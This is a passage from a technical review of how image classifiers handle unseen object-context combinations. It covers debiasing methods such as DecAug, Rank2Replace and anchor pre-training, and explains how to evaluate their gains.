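Uselis and colleagues also prove that, with additive features, k = 2 is enough to build a linear classifier that gets every unseen combination right. The result has four conditions:

- The features of every image are exactly the sum of one part for each attribute, including unlabelled ones such as position.
- The 2n parts for the two labelled attributes span 2n − 1 dimensions. This prevents a change of context from producing the same change in the features as a change of object.
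- Every filled cell has the same number of images, and the unlabelled attributes vary evenly within each cell.
- The filled cells form a ring. Object 1 appears in contexts 1 and 2, object 2 in contexts 2 and 3, and so on, until the last object appears in the last context and context 1.

The ring is easy to overlook because the theorem's wording mentions only two combinations per value. The hardest many-to-many split of Spawrious also has two combinations per value. However, bulldogs and dachshunds share beach and snow, while Labradors and corgis share mountain and desert, so no path leads from bulldog to desert. Additivity helps to tell a bulldog from a dachshund in the desert, but it cannot determine how a bulldog there differs from a Labrador. Adding one more combination, such as bulldogs in the desert, would connect the two halves.

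The proof contains a small error that does not affect the result. It treats the 2n filled cells as 2n independent equations, but one always follows from the others. For example, with two animals and two backgrounds, the sum of dog on grass and cat on snow equals the sum of dog on snow and cat on grass. The remaining 2n − 1 equations still determine every sum of an object part and a context part, and 2n − 1 matches the count of classes plus contexts minus one.

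The theorem also does not establish whether real networks meet its conditions. Uselis and colleagues tried the construction on features from four pretrained networks, estimating the parts from two combinations per value. The best network exceeded 90% on at least one attribute in every dataset, but no network was perfect. Additivity is therefore a reasonable approximation for only some attributes.

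### Domain diversity and object frequency in CLIP

Large web collections cover many more combinations, but not in a controlled way. Kempf and colleagues therefore chose their own mixtures of photographs and other picture styles, all of similar size, and trained CLIP models on them. They tested every model on the same sketches, whose classes all appeared in the training photographs.

| Added to the photographs | Condition tested | Accuracy on the sketches |
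|---|---|---|
| Almost nothing | New style | 19.5% |
| Sketches of other classes | Unseen combinations | 19.2% |
| Four other styles | New style | 30.1% |
| Four other styles, sketches of other classes | Unseen combinations | 28.1% |
| Four other styles, sketches of classes that are not possible answers in the test | Unseen combinations | 36.9% |
| Four other styles, sketches that include the tested classes | Seen combinations | 44.3% |

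Variety clearly helps, since adding four other styles raised accuracy by more than 10 points without any sketches from the collection used in the test. Adding sketches of other classes then lowered accuracy by 2 points. This small drop fits the false association described earlier between sketches and the classes seen as sketches. When Kempf and colleagues instead used sketches of classes that the test did not offer as answers, accuracy rose by 8.8 points. However, these sketches came from a different collection, so their number or variety may account for part of the gain.

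For the dogs and cats, the finding suggests that adding photographs of cats on snow can do harm because "cat" is a possible answer. Photographs of chairs or bicycles on snow would teach a network about snow without linking it to another animal. This is only an analogy, because a style changes the object itself. A sketched dog has no fur texture, while a dog on snow usually looks much like a dog on grass. Variety is also not always enough. CLIP still failed on Quickdraw, a set of quick, simple drawings, after training on all the other styles.

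Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, studied combinations of objects in existing web-scale collections. They selected test photographs whose objects had each occurred in a model's training data, but never all together. The models had to find the photograph that matched a caption, or the caption that matched a photograph. The correct match was among the top ten results almost as often for unseen combinations as for familiar ones, though the gap was slightly larger when the models searched for captions.

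The success rate depended on the *geometric mean* of the objects' frequencies. For two objects, this is the square root of the product of their frequencies. If one object appears in 1,000,000 training images and the other in 100, the geometric mean is 10,000, far below the ordinary average of about 500,000. Adding 100 images of the rare object would raise the geometric mean by 41%, but adding 100 of the common object would hardly change it. Wiedemer and colleagues therefore recommend balancing the number of images per object.

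Their result is less reassuring for a classifier that confuses dogs with cats on snow. A search for "dog" and "toaster" can succeed because the model recognises both, and neither object has to count as evidence against the other. A photograph of five objects also counts as an unseen combination if the training data include every pair of them but never all five together. The geometric mean does not depend on which objects appear together. In the table of dogs and cats, both animals have 110 images and snow has 100, so the forecast would be the same for either animal on snow. Wiedemer and colleagues expect the relationship to extend to objects and backgrounds, but they did not test this.

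### Pasted and generated images

When photographs of a combination such as dogs on snow are unavailable, a trainer can cut dogs out of photographs taken on grass and paste them onto snow from photographs of cats. Zaazou and Thomas's results on Waterbirds showed that this can work.

The choice of images to edit matters as much as the number. If the only composites in the training set are dogs on snow, a network can learn to label any image with rough pasted edges "dog". Adding equal numbers of pasted cats removes that clue, but the network could still classify composites by the animal and real photographs by the snow, which appears there only with cats. It would then fail on a real photograph of a dog on snow. The safest approach is to edit the real photographs of cats on snow too, pasting each cat onto a different snow scene. In the finished set, dogs and cats should be equally common among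 the composites and among the snow images.

An image generator can also produce images of dogs on snow from a text prompt, which need the checks on animals and edges described earlier. Most generators were probably trained on many images of dogs on snow, so their output adds information from outside the classifier's original training data. This is fine if the goal is a better classifier, but dogs on snow are then no longer an unseen combination.

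Generating more images does not guarantee better coverage of the combinations that people photograph. Wiedemer and colleagues tested a model trained on SynthCI-30M, a set of images generated to cover diverse combinations. This set lacked more of the combinations in their real test photographs than the web collections did. A trainer should therefore write prompts from a list of missing combinations rather than ask for variety in general.

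### Changing the features

Training on altered features avoids the need to draw a realistic picture. Bai, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *DecAug*, split a network into two branches, one that predicts the class and one that predicts the context, so their method needs context labels. Each training step does the following:

1. Compute the class loss and the context loss, and find the direction in which a change in the shared features would raise each loss fastest.
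2. Add a penalty equal to the squared cosine of the angle between the two directions. It is 0 if they are at right angles and 1 if they are parallel, so it encourages the branches to use different information.
3. Shift the context features by α × ε × g ÷ ‖g‖. Here g is the direction that raises the context loss fastest, ε is the maximum step, and α is a random number between 0 and 1.
4. Join the shifted context features to the unchanged class features, and train a final classifier to predict the original class.

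For a cat on snow, step 3 makes the context look less like snow to the network, while the label remains "cat". This weakens the link between snow and cats without producing a dog on snow. The method works less well when a context has only one class. If all the animals on grass are dogs, the shape of a dog helps to predict "grass", and the context branch may learn to use that shape.

On NICO, DecAug scored 85.23% on animals and 80.12% on vehicles, compared with 75.87% and 74.52% for ordinary training. JiGen, which trains a network to solve jigsaw puzzles made from the images as well as to classify them, scored almost as high, with 84.95% and 79.45%, so separating class from context may explain only a little of DecAug's improvement. Bai and colleagues conclude that DecAug generalises to unseen combinations of foreground and background, but they report no separate score for those combinations.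 They also describe the test contexts as absent from the training set, which would make this a test of new contexts.

The size of the shift, ε, also has to be chosen carefully. DecAug's average accuracy across the picture styles in PACS was 79.64% with no shift, 82.39% with ε = 1 and 61.86% with ε = 1,000.

### Rank2Replace

*Rank2Replace* (Feng, Liao and Lin, 2026) swaps context between images without using context labels. A frozen network divides each image into seven regions and describes each region with 256 numbers. A vision-language model, which can follow written instructions about images, ranks the regions by how useful they are for the task. During training, the method keeps the image's label and top region, and replaces the other six regions with those of the same rank from another randomly chosen image.

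This creates combinations that are missing from the training data. If a cat on snow receives the lower-ranked regions of a dog on grass, the result is roughly a cat on grass. In the table of dogs and cats, 100 of the 220 possible donors are on grass, so about 45% of the cats on snow would receive grass each time. Ideally, every animal would then appear in every context in the same proportions, but a lower-ranked region may contain the dog's tail or back legs.

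The method depends on the model's ranking of image regions. Replacing it with random rankings lowered average accuracy across four datasets from 80.43% to 62.16%. In a sample of 161 images with at least one region that showed clear evidence of the class, the model ranked such a region first in 154.

Feng and colleagues tested the method on three splits of NICO++ with 60 classes and six contexts. Each split held out two contexts for all classes, and the table gives the average accuracy over those two contexts.

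| Held-out contexts | Ordinary training | Low-ranked regions removed | Rank2Replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn and rock | 64.09% | 72.30% | 72.49% |
| Dim light and grass | 62.83% | 71.56% | 71.69% |
| Outdoor and water | 58.84% | 67.58% | 68.15% |

On NICO++, Rank2Replace beat ordinary training by 8 to 9 points, but removing the low-ranked regions without replacing them gained nearly as much. Most of the benefit there therefore seems to come from finding the object rather than from showing it in new surroundings. Replacement made more difference to worst-group accuracy averaged over all four datasets, which was 47.77% with ordinary training, 62.41% with removal and 65.28% with replacement.

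Rank2Replace's design is well suited to recognising dogs on snow when the training data includes cats on snow but not dogs on snow. The splits do not show whether it would help there, because they test new contexts. The standard version also needs to run the vision-language model on every new photograph, which takes about 0.27 seconds per photograph. Feng and colleagues offer versions with similar accuracy that ignore the order of the regions and need the ranking only in training.

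### Spending a collection budget

Together with the odds calculation, these studies suggest a procedure for deciding how many new photographs to collect for each combination, though none of them tests such a rule. Suppose a trainer has the Spawrious layout, with 100 photographs in each of the eight filled cells, and can collect 600 more.

1. **Count the cells.** Remove duplicates first, since they can make a cell look fuller than it is. Feng and colleagues removed 2,148 of 88,866 NICO++ images because they were exact copies or had copies with conflicting labels. If one class is rare in every context, bring its total closer to the others before refining its contexts.
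2. **Connect the table.** Find any groups of classes and contexts with no path between them. One extra cell would connect the two halves of this table, but a large network could memorise it as an exception. It is safer to give every breed one background from the other half.
3. **Set a minimum for each new cell.** If the class totals are equal, a rare combination needs more than N ÷ r photographs. Here N is the count of the commonest class in that context, and r is how strongly a typical object's appearance favours its own class. With N = 100 and r = 4, this is 25, so 30 photographs would shift the odds to 4 × 30/100 = 1.2 in favour of the right breed. The trainer can only guess r at this stage, and reweighting can reduce the number needed.
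4. **Keep some cells empty for the test.** Photographs of these combinations show whether the new training images help beyond their own cells.
5. **Spend the rest after a trial.** Train a classifier, measure accuracy in each new cell on photographs kept for this purpose, and buy more for the cells where errors would be most frequent or costly in use.

The plan for the four breeds could look like this.

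| Purpose | Combinations | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| First round of training | Bulldog in desert, dachshund on mountain, Labrador on beach, corgi on snow | 4 × 30 = 120 |
| Choosing settings and finding weak cells | The same four | 4 × 20 = 80 |
| Second round of training | Whichever of the four do worst | 100 |
| Final test | Bulldog on mountain, dachshund in desert, Labrador on snow, corgi on beach | 4 × 75 = 300 |

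Coverage rises from 8 to 12 of the 16 cells, and each background now appears in training with three breeds. The final test can measure accuracy on unseen combinations to within about 6 percentage points. For a fair comparison, the trainer should train a second classifier on the original photographs plus 220 more from the original 8 cells. If that many are not available, the trainer should instead remove 220 photographs at random from the enlarged set.

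The first classifier could also do worse than the original on the test cells. If so, partial exposure may have created a new false link, as in Kempf and colleagues' sketches. The classifier might now treat a beach as evidence against corgis and for three other breeds instead of two. The remedy is to add training images for those cells too and set aside different combinations for the next test. If a combination is too expensive to photograph, pasted images can fill its cell in training.

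## Using pretrained image encoders

Many classifiers start from an *encoder*, a network that has learned from a large general collection of images to turn each image into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*. Even if a task's own training photographs include no dogs on snow, the web images used to train an encoder probably include some. If one image in a million showed a dog on snow, a collection of 2 billion would contain 2,000 of them. A high score on dogs on snow may then be due to those images, so it is weak evidence that the classifier can handle a combination missing from all its training.

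### Three ways to use an encoder

CLIP's training brings the embedding of an image close to that of its caption, so the model can compare a photograph with a phrase. *Zero-shot classification* compares photographs with phrases that name the classes, and needs no training photographs from the task. Zaazou and Thomas, for example, put each class name into 40 templates such as "a photo of a …" and average the text embeddings for each class. They assign a photograph to the class whose average has the highest *cosine similarity* to the photograph's embedding. This measure is 1 if two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

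Training a *linear classifier on frozen features* uses the task's photographs to learn a weighted sum of the encoder's features for each class, and leaves the encoder unchanged. *Fine-tuning* changes the encoder too. The worst-group accuracies Zaazou and Thomas report for CLIP on Waterbirds show that both methods can learn correlations in the task's photographs.

| Use of CLIP | 95% of training birds on their usual background | 100% |
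|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 51.3% | 51.3% |
| Linear classifier on frozen features | 61.6% | 24.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 72.6% | 23.8% |

The zero-shot score is the same in both columns because it does not depend on the training birds. At 100%, the two trained classifiers do much worse than zero-shot classification, although all three use the same encoder. So even if CLIP's pretraining images included many waterbirds on land, training on a biased task can teach a classifier to rely on the background. Anyone with a biased training set should therefore measure zero-shot accuracy first. If a trained classifier does worse than zero-shot classification on unusual combinations, the task's training data are the likely cause.

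### CounterAnimal and later encoders

Zero-shot classification can also be biased, because web images show most animals in typical places. Qizhou Wang and colleagues published the CounterAnimal dataset in 2024 to test CLIP for this bias. It contains real photographs of each animal on a common background and on a rarer one, such as polar bears on ice and on grass. CLIP was much less accurate on the rarer backgrounds.

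Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025), in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, later used the dataset to test two other models, which had to choose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Without any training on the task, SigLIP 2, a newer encoder that also learns from captioned images, scored 91.95% on common backgrounds and 82.42% on rare ones, a gap of 9.5 points. A small ConvNeXt, a network trained on ImageNet labels, scored 87.26% and 71.62%, a gap of 15.6 points.

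Janouskova and colleagues describe the common backgrounds as ones where CLIP does well. If CLIP's results helped to define the two groups, the dataset is an especially hard test for CLIP, and a smaller gap for another model does not prove that it relies less on context. The labels also do not show how many of CLIP's training images contained polar bears on grass, so such combinations could be rare or unseen.

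### Embeddings as sums of object and background

The earlier calculation for dogs on snow assumed that a photograph's features are the sum of an object part and a context part. Zaazou and Thomas tested this assumption on 300,000 composites of COCO objects and Places backgrounds. They computed one embedding for the object alone, one for the background alone and one for the composite, then calculated

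additivity score = cosine similarity of v(composite) and v(object) + v.

For encoders of the same type and size (ViT-B/16), the average was 0.91 for SigLIP 2, 0.82 for CLIP and 0.66 for DINOv2, which learns from images without captions or labels. Encoders trained on ImageNet labels scored 0.72 to 0.75. Zaazou and Thomas suggest that the strong background component in SigLIP 2 and CLIP may explain many of their errors.

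The score is hard to interpret by itself. Suppose an encoder ignores backgrounds, so the composite has the same embedding as the object. If the object and background images have a cosine similarity of c, the score is √((1 + c)/2), which is 0.71 when c is 0 and 0.89 when c is 0.6. An encoder that gives all images fairly similar embeddings can therefore score highly even if it doesn't add the background's embedding to the object's. Zaazou and Thomas report the equivalent of c for text, but not for images.

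Changing an embedding and observing the prediction is a more direct test. Delanois, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Context is All You Need*, tried this with a photograph of a cow on a beach, which a network trained on ImageNet labelled "French bulldog". They averaged the network's features over six to eight web images each of farms and beaches. Moving the photograph's features towards the farm average produced the correct label, "ox", but only within a narrow range of shifts. A larger shift produced "barn". Moving the features away from the beach average at the same time widened the range. Moving them towards a city average never produced the correct label.

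Beyond the single cow example, the best shifts raised average accuracy by about 10 points on camera-trap images from new locations and on images in new styles. But the method requires knowing the context of the test images and having some of them to average, which is often unrealistic.

### Anchors averaged over random backgrounds

Zaazou and Thomas instead train the encoder to ignore the background, whatever it is. They call the method background-invariant anchor pre-training, and it takes place before the classifier sees the task's photographs:

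1. Cut out an object, paste it onto ten random backgrounds and average the original encoder's embeddings of the composites. The average, rescaled to length 1, is the object's *anchor*.
2. Paste the object onto other random backgrounds and train a copy of the encoder to minimise 1 − the cosine similarity between each new embedding and the anchor.
3. Freeze the new encoder and train a linear classifier on the task's photographs.

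If embeddings are additive, a dog's anchor is roughly the dog part plus an average background, and a cat's anchor is the cat part plus the same average, so the two differ only in the animal. With K backgrounds per anchor, the variance from the choice of backgrounds is proportional to 1/K, so an anchor with ten backgrounds has a tenth of the variance of an anchor with one.

The table gives worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds when every training bird is on its usual background.

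| Method | CLIP | SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, original encoder | 51.3% | 50.9% |
| Zero-shot, after anchor pre-training | 72.1% | 59.1% |
| Linear classifier, original encoder | 24.5% | 21.9% |
| Linear classifier, data-matched control | 71.4% | 76.8% |
| Linear classifier, after anchor pre-training | 91.8% | 92.7% |

The difference between 91.8% and zero-shot CLIP's 51.3% reflects both the new encoder and the training of a classifier. When only the encoder changes, the result rises from 51.3% to 72.1% for zero-shot classification and from 24.5% to 91.8% for a linear classifier.

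The data-matched control is an encoder trained on the same kind of composites, but with class labels instead of anchors. It shows how much of the gain comes from seeing birds on random backgrounds. This share depends on which version of CLIP training starts from. With weights from the LAION collection, the control scored 64.1% in a separate set of runs and the anchor method 92.2%. With OpenAI's original weights, they scored 87.4% and 91.1%. A linear classifier on those original weights scored 20.6%, so the composites alone provided about 95% of the anchor method's improvement over it. The remaining 3.7 points are within the variation between runs.

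Another experiment suggests that the anchors matter most when the classifier has to move from composites to real photographs. Zaazou and Thomas replaced them with two arbitrary directions at right angles, one for all waterbirds and one for all landbirds. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was still 90.2%, but on two pairs of similar birds from CounterAnimal it was only 11.7% and 7.1%. With proper anchors, worst-group accuracy on both pairs was more than 10 points higher than with the original encoders.

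Zaazou and Thomas think the encoder with arbitrary targets may have forgotten how to recognise real birds. But forgetting alone would give an average accuracy of about 50% on a choice between two species, whereas the averages were 23.1% and 14.7%. The linear classifier had trained on one background per species, and most errors probably came from test photographs with the backgrounds swapped. Evidently this encoder had not learned to ignore the background in photographs, although it had in composites.

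### Whether the combination is still unseen

In Waterbirds-100%, the linear classifier's training set has no landbirds on water or waterbirds on land, but the encoder's extra training includes both. That training uses birds from CUB and backgrounds from Places, as Waterbirds does. It puts about 5,000 birds on five random backgrounds each, drawn from 50 kinds, so around 500 of the 25,000 composites would show the ocean, many of them with landbirds.

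Zaazou and Thomas removed every bird in the Waterbirds validation and test sets from this extra training. They don't describe a similar step for the background photographs. In an appendix, they count Waterbirds as "in-distribution" for the random-target experiment, because the composites in pre-training and testing come from the same sources. The main experiment also uses the same sources for both.

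The combinations are therefore unseen by the linear classifier but not by the encoder. The composites in anchor pre-training have no class labels, so using them differs from adding labelled photographs of waterbirds on land. The result is still useful because it shows that someone with a completely biased training set can get good results by first pre-training on objects pasted onto random backgrounds. But it does not show that the system can recognise a combination absent from all its training.

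The test on NICO++ comes closer. Zaazou and Thomas used about 80,000 vehicles from COCO for the anchors but left out trucks and motorbikes. They then trained linear classifiers on pairs of vehicle types from NICO++, with each type in only one context. For example, all the cars were on grass and all the trucks on water. The test photographs also included the swapped contexts, in this case cars on water and trucks on grass.

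Anchor pre-training raised worst-group accuracy for cars and trucks by 30 points over the original CLIP encoder, and the results for bikes and motorbikes followed a similar pattern. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest score of any group, so trucks on grass scored at least the final worst-group figure, even though the cut-out vehicles included no trucks. An encoder that learns to ignore grass behind cars and buses can apparently ignore it behind trucks too.

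This is the study's best evidence for transfer to a missing combination, but trucks look much like buses, and CLIP's original training images probably included trucks on grass. Zaazou and Thomas did not count these images. A stricter test would take an encoder whose training images can be searched, remove the images of that combination and retrain the encoder. Kempf and colleagues did something similar when they controlled which sketches were in CLIP's training data.

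The method makes the encoder worse at recognising backgrounds, which object scores do not measure. After pre-training on birds, CLIP's zero-shot accuracy fell from 81% to 1% on photographs of the ocean without birds, and from 93% to 0% on classrooms. The encoder is therefore a poor choice if the surroundings help to identify the object. Fine-tuning it on a biased training set also undid much of the benefit, so it has to stay frozen.

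The cut-outs, however, can be few and rough. With 50 birds, each on at least 16 backgrounds, CLIP's worst-group accuracy stayed within 3 percentage points of the full result. Cutting the birds out as rectangular boxes, which kept some of the original background, lowered worst-group accuracy from 91.6% to 82.5%.

### Removing biases described in words

Composites are unnecessary if a phrase such as "a country road" can be used to find the part of an embedding to remove. PRISM (2025) prompts a language model with only the class names to list contexts that might mislead a classifier. The language model then generates scene descriptions in which class and context vary independently. From these, PRISM learns a transformation that gives descriptions similar embeddings if they differ only in context, and applies it to the image embeddings.

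Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, tested this on UrbanCars, where both the background and a second object are misleading. They used a larger CLIP encoder and trained a linear classifier on the features from each method. The last column of the table gives accuracy in the worst group with both cues unusual. The single-run scores all correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 62, so the group probably has 62 images.

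| Features | All test images | Worst group with both cues unusual |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 83.87% | 38.71% (24 of 62) |
| PRISM | 61.49% | 3.23% (2 of 62) |
| PRISM, told the true biases | 67.94% | 17.74% (11 of 62) |
| Pairwise method of Mertia and colleagues | 90.59% | 81.18% (average of three runs) |

PRISM did much worse than no debiasing. One reason is that a language model can predict that urban cars often appear in cities, but not that UrbanCars images have a fire hydrant or a cow pasted beside each car. Mertia and colleagues replaced the model's predictions with descriptions of the true biases. This helped, but PRISM still scored below the original features.

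The two biases appear to overlap in CLIP's embeddings. The direction from country to urban backgrounds and the direction from country to urban objects have a cosine similarity of 0.58. Removing only the background direction would leave √(1 − 0.58²), or 81%, of the object direction's length. The classifier could then rely on what remains, which is the Whac-A-Mole pattern described earlier.

However, overlap cannot fully explain why PRISM fails when it is given both biases. Removing the whole plane that contains the two bias directions would eliminate both biases, however much they overlap, but removing the directions one after the other, or only partly, could leave some bias behind. PRISM may also remove information about the cars. The class names include "urban" and "country", so a direction that separates urban from country backgrounds may also help to separate the classes. Mertia and colleagues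 mention the loss of class information as a possible cause, and the drop in overall accuracy is consistent with it, but the 0.58 measures only the overlap between the biases.

PRISM did better on some tasks with a single bias. On BFFHQ, where the task is to classify faces by age, it raised worst-group accuracy from 78.0% to 83.2% when 0.5% of the training images were bias-conflicting. But on Waterbirds, it lowered worst-group accuracy from 73.67% to 64.79%. A method like this is worth comparing with a plain linear classifier on the same features.

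### Moving similar pairs apart

Mertia and colleagues propose a method that can be used without naming the bias. It finds pairs of training images from different classes that have very similar embeddings. An urban car and a country car are more likely to form such a pair if both are on a country road. In UrbanCars, 18.1% of all 16 million pairs of images from different classes share a background type or second-object type. Among the 986 most similar pairs, 94.8% do.

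The method learns one linear transformation of the embeddings. It pushes each of these similar pairs apart until their cosine similarity falls below a set value, and it pulls together images of the same class that were far apart. In a single run, worst-group accuracy was 83.87% when it did both, 48.39% when it only pushed pairs apart and 6.45% when it only pulled images together.

The claimed score of 81.18% matches the main results table. It corresponds to 151 correct answers out of 186 over three runs, and the reported spread fits runs with 50, 50 and 51 correct. The supplement agrees less well with the table. For single runs, it gives 83.87% with a linear classifier and 66.13% when the transformed image embeddings are compared with text, as in zero-shot classification. The main table also gives 81.18% for the text comparison, with a standard deviation of only 2.28 points, and Mertia and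 colleagues do not explain why the supplement's figure is so much lower. The result with a linear classifier is therefore more dependable.

The overall accuracy reported for the baseline, the original features, is also inconsistent. It is 81.18% in the main table but 83.87% in the supplement, and the table above uses the supplement's figure. Eight groups of 62 would make 496 test images, and only 83.87% corresponds to a whole number of correctly classified images.

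Changing the encoder can help as much as debiasing. A plain linear classifier on DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2, scored 80.65% in the worst group, about the same as CLIP with the pairwise method. Adding the pairwise method to DINOv3 raised the score to 83.87%, which is only two more correct images. With SigLIP, the predecessor of SigLIP 2, the method raised the score more, from 62.90% to 87.10%.

The UrbanCars results concern rare combinations, which the pairwise method depends on because two images from different classes can share a misleading context only if at least one of them is bias-conflicting. If a training set had cats but no dogs on snow, the method could not pair a dog and a cat in that context. It would have to rely on pairs in other contexts, such as a dog and a cat in water, which may do little to weaken the link between snow and "cat".

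### Separate views of the object and the full image

The methods so far try to remove context from the embedding. Janouskova and colleagues keep it available by classifying the photograph twice, once as a whole and once cropped to the object. A detector first proposes boxes around possible objects and gives each an *objectness* score w, which measures how likely the box is to contain a complete object of any kind. The classifier labels every crop with a confidence p, and the method keeps the crop with the highest w × p. It uses that crop's label if

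w × p(crop) > w₁ × p(full image),

where w₁ is the highest objectness score in the photograph. Otherwise, it uses the label for the full image.

If the chosen crop also has the highest objectness score, the final label is whichever prediction has higher confidence, the one for the crop or the one for the full image. In one example, CLIP labels a cropped car "plug" with 46% confidence and the full image "car" with 80%, so the final label is "car". In another, it labels a cropped apple "apple" with 99% confidence and the full image "tennis ball" with 89%, so the final label is "apple".

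The table shows accuracies without training on crops. Hard ImageNet contains photographs with strong links between object and background, and ImageNet-A contains natural photographs that classifiers often get wrong. The last two columns come from CounterAnimal.

| Model and view | ImageNet | Hard ImageNet | ImageNet-A | Common backgrounds | Rare backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt, full image | 82.35% | 81.33% | 10.36% | 87.26% | 71.62% |
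| ConvNeXt, crop | 82.23% | 76.40% | 29.99% | 89.15% | 77.64% |
| ConvNeXt, combined | 83.38% | 81.33% | 25.64% | 89.96% | 77.69% |
| SigLIP 2, full image | 82.12% | 74.40% | 60.93% | 91.95% | 82.42% |
| SigLIP 2, crop | 77.15% | 57.33% | 64.63% | 90.96% | 83.02% |
| SigLIP 2, combined | 82.41% | 73.07% | 65.87% | 92.58% | 84.31% |

Cropping helps most when the surroundings are misleading and can hurt when they are informative. With SigLIP 2, cropping gained 0.6 points on rare backgrounds but lost 5 on ImageNet and 17 on Hard ImageNet. Combining the views recovered nearly all of these losses. Janouskova and colleagues acknowledge that some of the improvement may come from using two predictions. They attribute the remaining loss on Hard ImageNet to the detector, which sometimes selects the wrong object.

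The rule works less well when the classifier is confidently wrong about the full image. On Spawrious, a ConvNeXt trained on full images scored 37.91%, one trained on crops 94.31%, and the two combined 82.95%. Context was misleading in this test, so using it lowered the score by 11 points compared with crops alone. The high score for crops is relevant to unseen combinations of object and background, which most Spawrious splits test. But the scores that Janouskova and colleagues quote for other methods match those from the split where CORAL did best, so the many-to-many splits may be harder for crops too.

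Keeping the surroundings helps classifiers recognise some objects. On FungiTastic, a collection of fungus photographs, cropping lowered a ConvNeXt's accuracy from 47.57% to 44.96%, and combining the views raised it to 48.17%. Many fungi grow only in certain places, so the background is evidence about the species.

### Multimodal language models in unexpected scenes

Multimodal language models combine an image encoder with a language model, so a user can ask whether a photograph contains a particular object. *ORIC* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2025) tests whether context also misleads these models. Its benchmark has 2,000 yes-or-no questions about 1,000 COCO photographs. Half the questions are about objects that are present, and half are about objects that are absent.

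For the first half, the researchers gave GPT-5 the names of the larger objects in a photograph and asked which of the smaller ones were unlikely to be there, such as a train in an office. For the second half, they used CLIP to find absent objects that suited the scene, such as a ball missing from a baseball field. A model that relies on context will tend to miss the train and report the absent ball.

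The main score is the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no" answers. Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model, scored highest at 79.55%, and GPT-5 scored 78.61%. The version of GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so these results don't show how the newest models perform. GPT-5 also helped choose the questions, which may have made the test harder for it than for the other models, since it had already rated the objects as unlikely.

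In a smaller experiment, Li and colleagues took 50 questions from POPE, an existing benchmark, and changed the object in each question but not the photograph. When the answer was "yes", they chose another object that was in the photograph but less expected in the scene. When it was "no", they chose another absent object that suited the scene better. GPT-5's score fell from 100% to 60.79%. Because the photographs had not changed, they conclude that context alone caused the drop. But some of the new objects may have been smaller or harder to see.

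A comparison by object size partly addresses this. GPT-5 found 94.30% of the large objects in POPE and 84.34% of those in ORIC. For small objects, the figures were 78.24% and 67.85%. The gap between the benchmarks is about 10 points for both sizes, so size does not fully explain it. This gap is a better estimate of the effect of context than the drop of nearly 40 points, although objects within a size group can still differ in visibility.

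Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on 600 similar questions about other COCO photographs, rewarding correct answers, which raised its overall score from 79.55% to 82.79%. The model improved more at rejecting absent objects that the scene suggested, such as a ball (from 84.68% to 89.83%), than at finding present objects that were out of place, such as a train in an office (from 74.55% to 75.92%).

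## Judging whether a debiasing method works beyond its training contexts

A debiasing method can raise a benchmark score without helping a classifier recognise dogs on snow when the training images included none, because the gain may come entirely from combinations of object and context that did appear in training. Finding the source of the gain takes several checks, which the tester should plan before training anything, since a mistake in sorting the test images or choosing the settings affects every later result.

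### Score each condition separately

The tester first uses the two counts described earlier to sort the test images into four groups: frequent combinations, rare combinations, unseen combinations and new contexts. The line between frequent and rare is arbitrary, so the tester should set it before seeing any results, for example at 20 training images. Accuracy should then be measured separately for each group, because readers cannot tell from a pooled score, such as the causal attention module's published gain on rare contexts, which of the last three groups improved.

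The tester should also check the cats on snow, because a classifier that simply answers "dog" more often on snow will recognise more of the dogs there but mislabel more of the cats. Yang and colleagues similarly found on several benchmarks that as worst-group accuracy rose, the lowest *precision* of any class tended to fall. A class's precision is the share of images labelled as that class that belong to it. On CelebA, group DRO had a higher worst-group accuracy than ERM (89.0% compared with 62.6%), but its lowest precision was worse (61.5% compared with 76.4%).

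Li and colleagues warn that the attributes people annotate may differ from the ones a model relies on, so sorting images by labelled context can miss part of the problem. If most dogs in the training images wear collars, the classifier may rely on the collars, and scores for each background will not show this. Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, tried a substitute for labels on the face photographs in CelebA. They grouped the images into six clusters by their DINOv2 features, trained on four clusters and tested on the other two. This takes little effort, but someone still has to look at the images to learn what each cluster has in common.

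### Restore the missing combinations as a control

A classifier may have low accuracy on dogs on snow because its training data contained no such images, or because dogs on snow are hard to recognise. To separate these causes, the tester trains a second classifier on the same total number of images, including the missing combinations. The invented grid of dogs and cats could change as follows.

| Training set | Dog: grass, water, snow | Cat: grass, water, snow | Total |
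|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100, 10, 0 | 0, 10, 100 | 220 |
| A few images restored | 90, 10, 10 | 10, 10, 90 | 220 |
| Fully restored | 50, 10, 50 | 50, 10, 50 | 220 |

Each set has 110 images of each animal, so neither the total nor the class balance can explain a difference in accuracy. The fully restored set fills the empty cells and removes the correlation between ground and animal. The middle set also fills the cells but leaves the correlation strong, so the difference in accuracy between these two sets shows how much harm rarity does by itself. The restored photographs must not appear in the test.

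Suppose ERM gets 40% of dogs on snow right with the original set and 75% with the fully restored one. The missing photographs and the misleading correlation then account for 35 points. The remaining errors are due to other causes, such as glare or too little training data overall. If a debiasing method trained on the original set scores 54%, it has closed

(54 − 40) ÷ (75 − 40) = 40%

of the gap.

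Running the debiasing method on the restored set is also worthwhile. Jeon and colleagues did something similar by including a training set in which all combinations were equally common. Their image distortions, such as random changes of colour and shape, raised accuracy even with this set. Some of their benefit under biased training may therefore be a general improvement, which is useful but is not evidence of debiasing.

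### Allow for small cells

If a classifier gets 40 of 50 images right, its accuracy is 80%, with a standard error of

√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 50) = 0.057,

or 5.7 percentage points. A 95% interval runs from about 67% to 89%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many images.

Comparing two classifiers on the same images can be more precise than testing them on separate sets, because only the images on which they disagree affect the difference in accuracy. Suppose a new method corrects eight of ERM's errors on those 50 images and makes three new ones. Accuracy rises by 10 points with a standard error of 6.5, compared with about 8 if each classifier were tested on a separate set of 50 images. If both classifiers were equally good, a split at least as uneven as eight to three would still occur about 23% of the time.
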